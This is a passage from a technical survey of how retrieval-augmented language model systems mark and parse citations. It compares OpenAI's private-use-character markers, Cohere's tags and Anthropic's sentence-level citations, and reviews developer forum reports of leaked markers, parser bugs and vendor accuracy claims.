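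The comparison should include only facts that the model can state without documents. Otherwise, the score might just distinguish familiar topics from unfamiliar ones. The comparison would also need many questions, because Abbas and colleagues found only 35 memory answers among 800 questions with Qwen2.5-7B. At that rate, collecting 200 would take about 4,600 questions. For the cases in the top right, researchers could look for sentences that become much less probable when researchers delete a document that does not support those sentences.

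Earlier findings give some reason to expect a weak result. Abbas and colleagues found that in five of six models, the probability of the disputed value, measured with the documents in the prompt, did not indicate where the value came from. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the documents worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but it too mostly measured the model's existing knowledge. LoDIT computes its scores only with the documents present. However, a label's logit could contain information that the probability of a date does not, so the experiment is still needed.

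No published study appears to have run this test on identifier tokens. The closest evidence comes from Chuang and colleagues, who compared several ways to choose among the ten proposed citations on HotpotQA:

| Citation chosen by | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| No selection | 64.1 |
| Highest probability of the citation itself | 63.4 |
| Greatest length | 65.1 |
| Largest drop when the cited text is deleted | 66.6 |
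| Highest probability with only the cited text | 67.0 |
| Both removal measures | 68.8 |

The probabilities the model assigned to citations did not help, while the removal measures did, which suggests that a citation's probability and its causal effect can differ considerably. But these citations were strings of several tokens, and the model had not been trained to tie their probabilities to particular documents, whereas LoDIT's training does this for its labels.

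## Identifiers in deployed systems: documentation and fault reports

In a commercial product, software has to find each citation marker in the model's output, remove it and show the reader a link. Companies describe parts of this process in their documentation, and developers describe its failures on public forums. Some companies reserve characters or tokens to mark where a citation or a document begins and ends, but none of the documented designs gives each document its own token.

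### How OpenAI marks a citation

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, sets out a marker with these parts:

| Part | Example | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening character | U+E200 | Reserved character |
| Type of citation | cite | Ordinary text |
| Divider | U+E202 | Reserved character |
| Source ID | turn0search0 | Ordinary text |
| Line locator (optional, after another divider) | L8-L13 | Ordinary text |
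| Closing character | U+E201 | Reserved character |

The three reserved characters come from a private-use range in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode itself assigns no characters to that range. Ordinary text almost never contains the reserved characters, so software can find a citation without mistaking the word "cite" for one, provided the system filters those characters out of retrieved documents.

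The guide does not state whether each reserved character is a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. The source ID is ordinary text and probably takes several tokens, so software cannot compare two documents by reading one logit for each.

The first number in a source ID gives the index of the model's tool call, and the last gives the index of the result within that call, both starting from 0. So turn1file2 is the third file from the second call. This keeps IDs unique across several searches. But if the last number follows the search ranking, 0 always marks the top result, and a model could become biased toward that number. LoDIT's random labels avoid this problem.

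#### Parsing one citation

Suppose the model writes "A rib steak comes from the rib primal." and then a marker with the source ID turn0search1 and the locator L8-L13. The guide includes sample code that processes the marker as follows:

1. Find the opening character, the word "cite" and a divider, then read on to the next closing character.
2. Split the text in between at each divider. This gives turn0search1 and L8-L13.
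3. If the last piece looks like a line range, set it aside as the locator.
4. Check that every other piece contains only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. If one does not, skip the whole citation.
5. Record the source ID, the locator and the marker's position in the answer.
6. Remove the markers from the answer, starting with the last, so that the recorded positions of the earlier ones stay correct.

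The developer's software then looks up turn0search1 and displays a link to lines 8 to 13. It should first check that the source exists, because step 4 tests only the form of an ID. An invented ID such as turn0search99 would pass that test, unless constrained decoding had prevented the model from writing it.

The sample code also shows how a parser can misread a correct marker. The Python version appears to have an extra backslash in its pattern for line ranges, so the pattern matches a literal backslash instead of a digit. "L8-L13" then fails the test for a locator but passes the test for a source ID, so the code returns it as a second document. The JavaScript version does not have this error.

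#### Simple IDs and familiar formats

OpenAI's guide generally advises developers to let the model write only the source ID and have their software work out the exact location, because mixing IDs and locations too early tends to increase formatting errors. A line range gives the model two more numbers to get right. The guide therefore recommends blocks, such as one paragraph of a contract, as the default unit for citations, although it also includes a prompt that requires line ranges. FullCite's results support this advice, since its models found the right document more often than the right passage.

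OpenAI also recommends its own markers because they closely match those in its models' training. It warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more errors, especially when the model does little reasoning or the task is hard. In the guide's examples, a ready-made marker appears above each source in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it. The guide gives no error rates for any format, so it does not show how much the recommended markers help.

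The advice counts against new identifier tokens for most customers of a hosted model. A token the model has never seen is a completely unfamiliar format, and customers who can only send text to the model cannot train the token's embedding. The company that trains the model could add such tokens, as could anyone who fine-tunes a model with public weights.

### Other companies' designs

#### Cohere

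An OpenAI marker marks a single point in the answer, while a Cohere citation covers a stretch of words. In an example from Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the model has two documents about penguins and answers "The tallest penguins are the Emperor penguins. They only live in Antarctica." The system returns this text with a separate list of citations. The first covers characters 29 to 46 ("Emperor penguins.") and gives doc:0 as the source. Developers can also choose their own document IDs.

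Command A+, an open model from May 2026, itself writes tags around the cited words. Its model card contains the example `<co>10000</co: 0:[0]>` (Cohere's *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*). The first tag marks the start of the cited words, and the second marks their end and gives the source as result 0 of tool call 0.

These tags are probably ordinary text. Cohere's *gobindings* (2026), the documentation for part of its parser, includes sample output in which the opening tag arrives in three pieces, " <", "co" and ">", while the special token that starts the response arrives in one. If the pieces correspond to tokens, neither the delimiter nor the identifier is a special token. But the sample uses an older format than Command A+, which may split the tags differently.

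The position of the source number affects when the model must choose a document. Cohere's *melody* (2026), the overview of the same parser, gives an example with the number in both tags, `<co: 1>world</co: 1>`, so the model picks the source before it writes the cited word. With Command A+'s tags, the model can write the cited words first and then pick the source.

Cohere also offers two citation modes. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer before it adds citations. In "fast" mode, it cites as it writes, which Cohere describes as slightly less precise. Readers can't compare the modes using the documentation, because the sample code for accurate mode selects fast mode. The choice may also have no effect on the prompt for newer models. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, supports two of Cohere's prompt formats, and in the newer one both modes simply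 turn citations on.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's system divides documents into sentences before the model reads them. In an example from Anthropic's *Citations*, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model answers that the grass is green, the system returns the document's number, the character range 0 to 20, and the sentence. For a PDF it returns page numbers, and for blocks the developer has prepared it returns block numbers.

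The model writes its citations in a standard internal format, which Anthropic's software converts into these locations. The documentation does not describe that format, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains reserved tokens. The software copies the quotation from the document, so the model cannot misquote it. SPIRE's sentence labels also prevent misquotation. According to Anthropic's tutorial *Citations* (2024), the feature never cites a document or location that the developer did not supply.

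The feature does not guarantee that every statement has a citation. If a developer asks for only JSON, a format for structured data, the answer may contain few or no citations. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field instead, then checking that each field has a value and a source.

#### AI21 and Pleias

AI21 and Pleias, which both release model weights, use special tokens as delimiters. AI21's Jamba has one pair that encloses the documents and another that encloses the citations. Pleias has pairs that enclose a source, an analysis of the sources and the answer. Neither set includes a token for an individual document, so the labels that distinguish documents must consist of other tokens. Land and Bartolo found many untrained special tokens in the first version of Jamba, which would leave room for identifier tokens.

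| System | Delimiter | Identifier | Who turns the marker into a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, custom prompt | Reserved characters | Ordinary text | The developer's software |
| OpenAI, built-in search | Reserved characters | Ordinary text | OpenAI's servers |
| Cohere | Tags, probably ordinary text | Numbers for the tool call and result | Cohere's servers, or its parser on the developer's machine |
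| Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Anthropic's servers |
| Jamba and Pleias | Special tokens | No special token for each document | The software that runs the model |

#### Claims about which documents a model used

Some of this documentation presents citations as a record of what the model used. Cohere's *Documents and Citations* says that they show "which documents the model relied upon". Anthropic (2025) said that its feature references the exact passages Claude uses to generate its responses. Neither company reports a test in which it removed or altered a document. Abbas and colleagues' value swaps showed that writing a citation inline does not establish that the model used the cited document either. Without a removal or alteration test, readers should take these citations as pointers to possible support.

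### Markers in the visible text

When developers use OpenAI's built-in web or file search, OpenAI's servers should remove the markers and return the sources separately as annotations, so developers do not have to parse the markers themselves. For a web search, the annotations list the cited URLs (OpenAI). Since 2025, developers have complained on OpenAI's forum that some markers stay in the text. Many programs do not display the markers' private-use characters, so readers see strings such as "citeturn0search2turn0search4".

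The reports cover several generations of models. In *Unexpected citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*, developers describe occasional leaks with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. One saw many more after moving to GPT-5.1, and another saw them only when web search was combined with a setting that forces the output into a fixed data structure. *Citation format differs in GPT-4.1-mini file search* describes leaks in an older format, with visible markers made of thick square brackets, numbers and a dagger, so the problem is not specific to private-use characters.

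A marker can also end up outside the answer. In *Multiple issues using `web_search_preview` with gpt-5*, a developer asked GPT-5 in August 2025 whether the Detroit Tigers had won the day before. The model put its reply, including a raw marker, into the arguments of a function in the developer's own software. The response contained no ordinary text and no annotations.

The leaks continued in 2026. In *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output*, the developer of a chatbot on GPT-5.2 reports that clients saw the strings and took them for a system error. The strings seemed to appear more often with GPT-5.4. A support reply in *Unexpected citations from native web search calls* says that no prompt change alone is a confirmed fix. It advises developers to build their links from the annotations, which gives readers working links but does not remove the stray text.

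### Model errors and parsing errors

A leaked marker can mean that the model wrote it incorrectly or that the software failed to recognise a correct one. The raw output, including any invisible characters, often shows which happened.

A fault in June 2026 was clearly on the software side. *File Citations bug in file_search citations using gpt-5.5* includes a complete response with three markers. Each had its opening character, divider and closing character in the right order, but all three remained in the text and the list of annotations was empty. Others reported the same fault with GPT-5.4, and one found that updating OpenAI's client software did not help. OpenAI staff acknowledged the fault and later announced a fix, and a developer confirmed that the annotations had returned.

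The August 2026 report, *Streamed web_search citations leaking citation markers into text output*, is harder to interpret. A developer using GPT-5.5 found visible markers even though the annotations were fine, apparently more often when a marker contained several sources. Another forum member blamed the model, saying it should have closed the citation after the first source but instead repeated the divider and added a second, possibly invented source. The developer accepted this as the probable cause, but nobody from OpenAI confirmed it in the thread.

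OpenAI's guide casts some doubt on that diagnosis. One of its sample prompts tells the model to put several source IDs in a single marker, separated by dividers, which is the pattern the forum member called an error. Another requires a separate marker for each source, and the guide's sample parser accepts both forms. The instructions for the built-in search may differ, but if the model has learned both forms and OpenAI's servers recognise only single-source markers, the fault is instead a mismatch between the model and the servers.

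The annotations could narrow this down. If a source in the leaked marker has an annotation at that position, the server must have read the marker and failed to remove it. If only the other citations in the answer have annotations, the server did not recognise the leaked marker. It is unclear from the developer's description which happened.

Forum members have also suggested that private-use characters are too rare in training for the model to write them reliably. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its models trained on very similar markers. The model could still easily confuse the divider with the closing character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, each takes three bytes and only the last byte differs. If the tokenizer splits them into bytes, the two characters share their first two tokens and differ only in the third.

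If one citation is missing its closing character, the next citation can fail too. The guide's sample parser would read on to the end of the next citation, find ordinary words in between, and skip the whole stretch. Both markers would stay in the text, even though the model wrote the second one correctly. A more tolerant parser could recover the second citation, but it would still have to check each source ID against the list of real sources.

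Software can also remove too much text. In *Responses with File Search*, a developer found in 2025 that the answer was missing characters wherever it had a citation, sometimes including the symbols that hold a table together. No markers leaked, and the developer suspected that OpenAI's software was deleting text along with them. Another developer saw the fault when web search and file search were both available but the model used only file search. The fault stopped when they turned web search off. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation.

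Citing with a single identifier token would prevent the closing error, because there would be nothing to close. LoDIT avoids leaked markers because it reads scores and keeps labels out of the answer. But a system whose model writes identifier tokens still needs software to recognise and replace them, so a fault like the one in June could affect it too.

### Error rates and company evaluations

The forum reports show that these faults occur but not how often, because developers post about failures and nobody counts the answers that worked. All of the complaints here concern OpenAI, but that may be because it has many users or an active forum, so they are not evidence that its markers fail more often than Cohere's or Anthropic's.

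*Responses API* (2026) gives one developer's counts of a related failure, malformed JSON rather than leaked citations, from GPT-5.4 mini when file search and web search are on. With the original settings, 3 or 4 of 20 runs failed. With one option turned off, none of 15 runs failed, but 2 of 20 failed in a second test of the same change. A fault that affects 10% of runs has about a 21% chance of not appearing in 15 runs, so a remedy for leaked markers can easily seem to work when it has changed nothing.

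Anthropic has published the closest thing to a comparison of designs. In its internal evaluations, the built-in feature outperformed most custom implementations and increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15%, though the typical gain may be much smaller. The built-in feature also differs from a custom prompt in several ways, including how it divides the documents and what produces the quotations, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the marker. In a tutorial, Anthropic also claims that the feature has higher recall and precision than prompting, but gives no figures.

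In the same announcement, Endex, a financial software company that uses the feature, reports that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%. The error rate does not separate invented sources from malformed markers. The 0% result is also less certain if Endex checked few responses. If it had checked 100 and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

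Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports results for reasoning, coding, translation and questions about company files, but not for citation accuracy or the rate of malformed tags. None of these companies appears to have published a test that changes only the form of the identifier and keeps the model, documents and questions the same.
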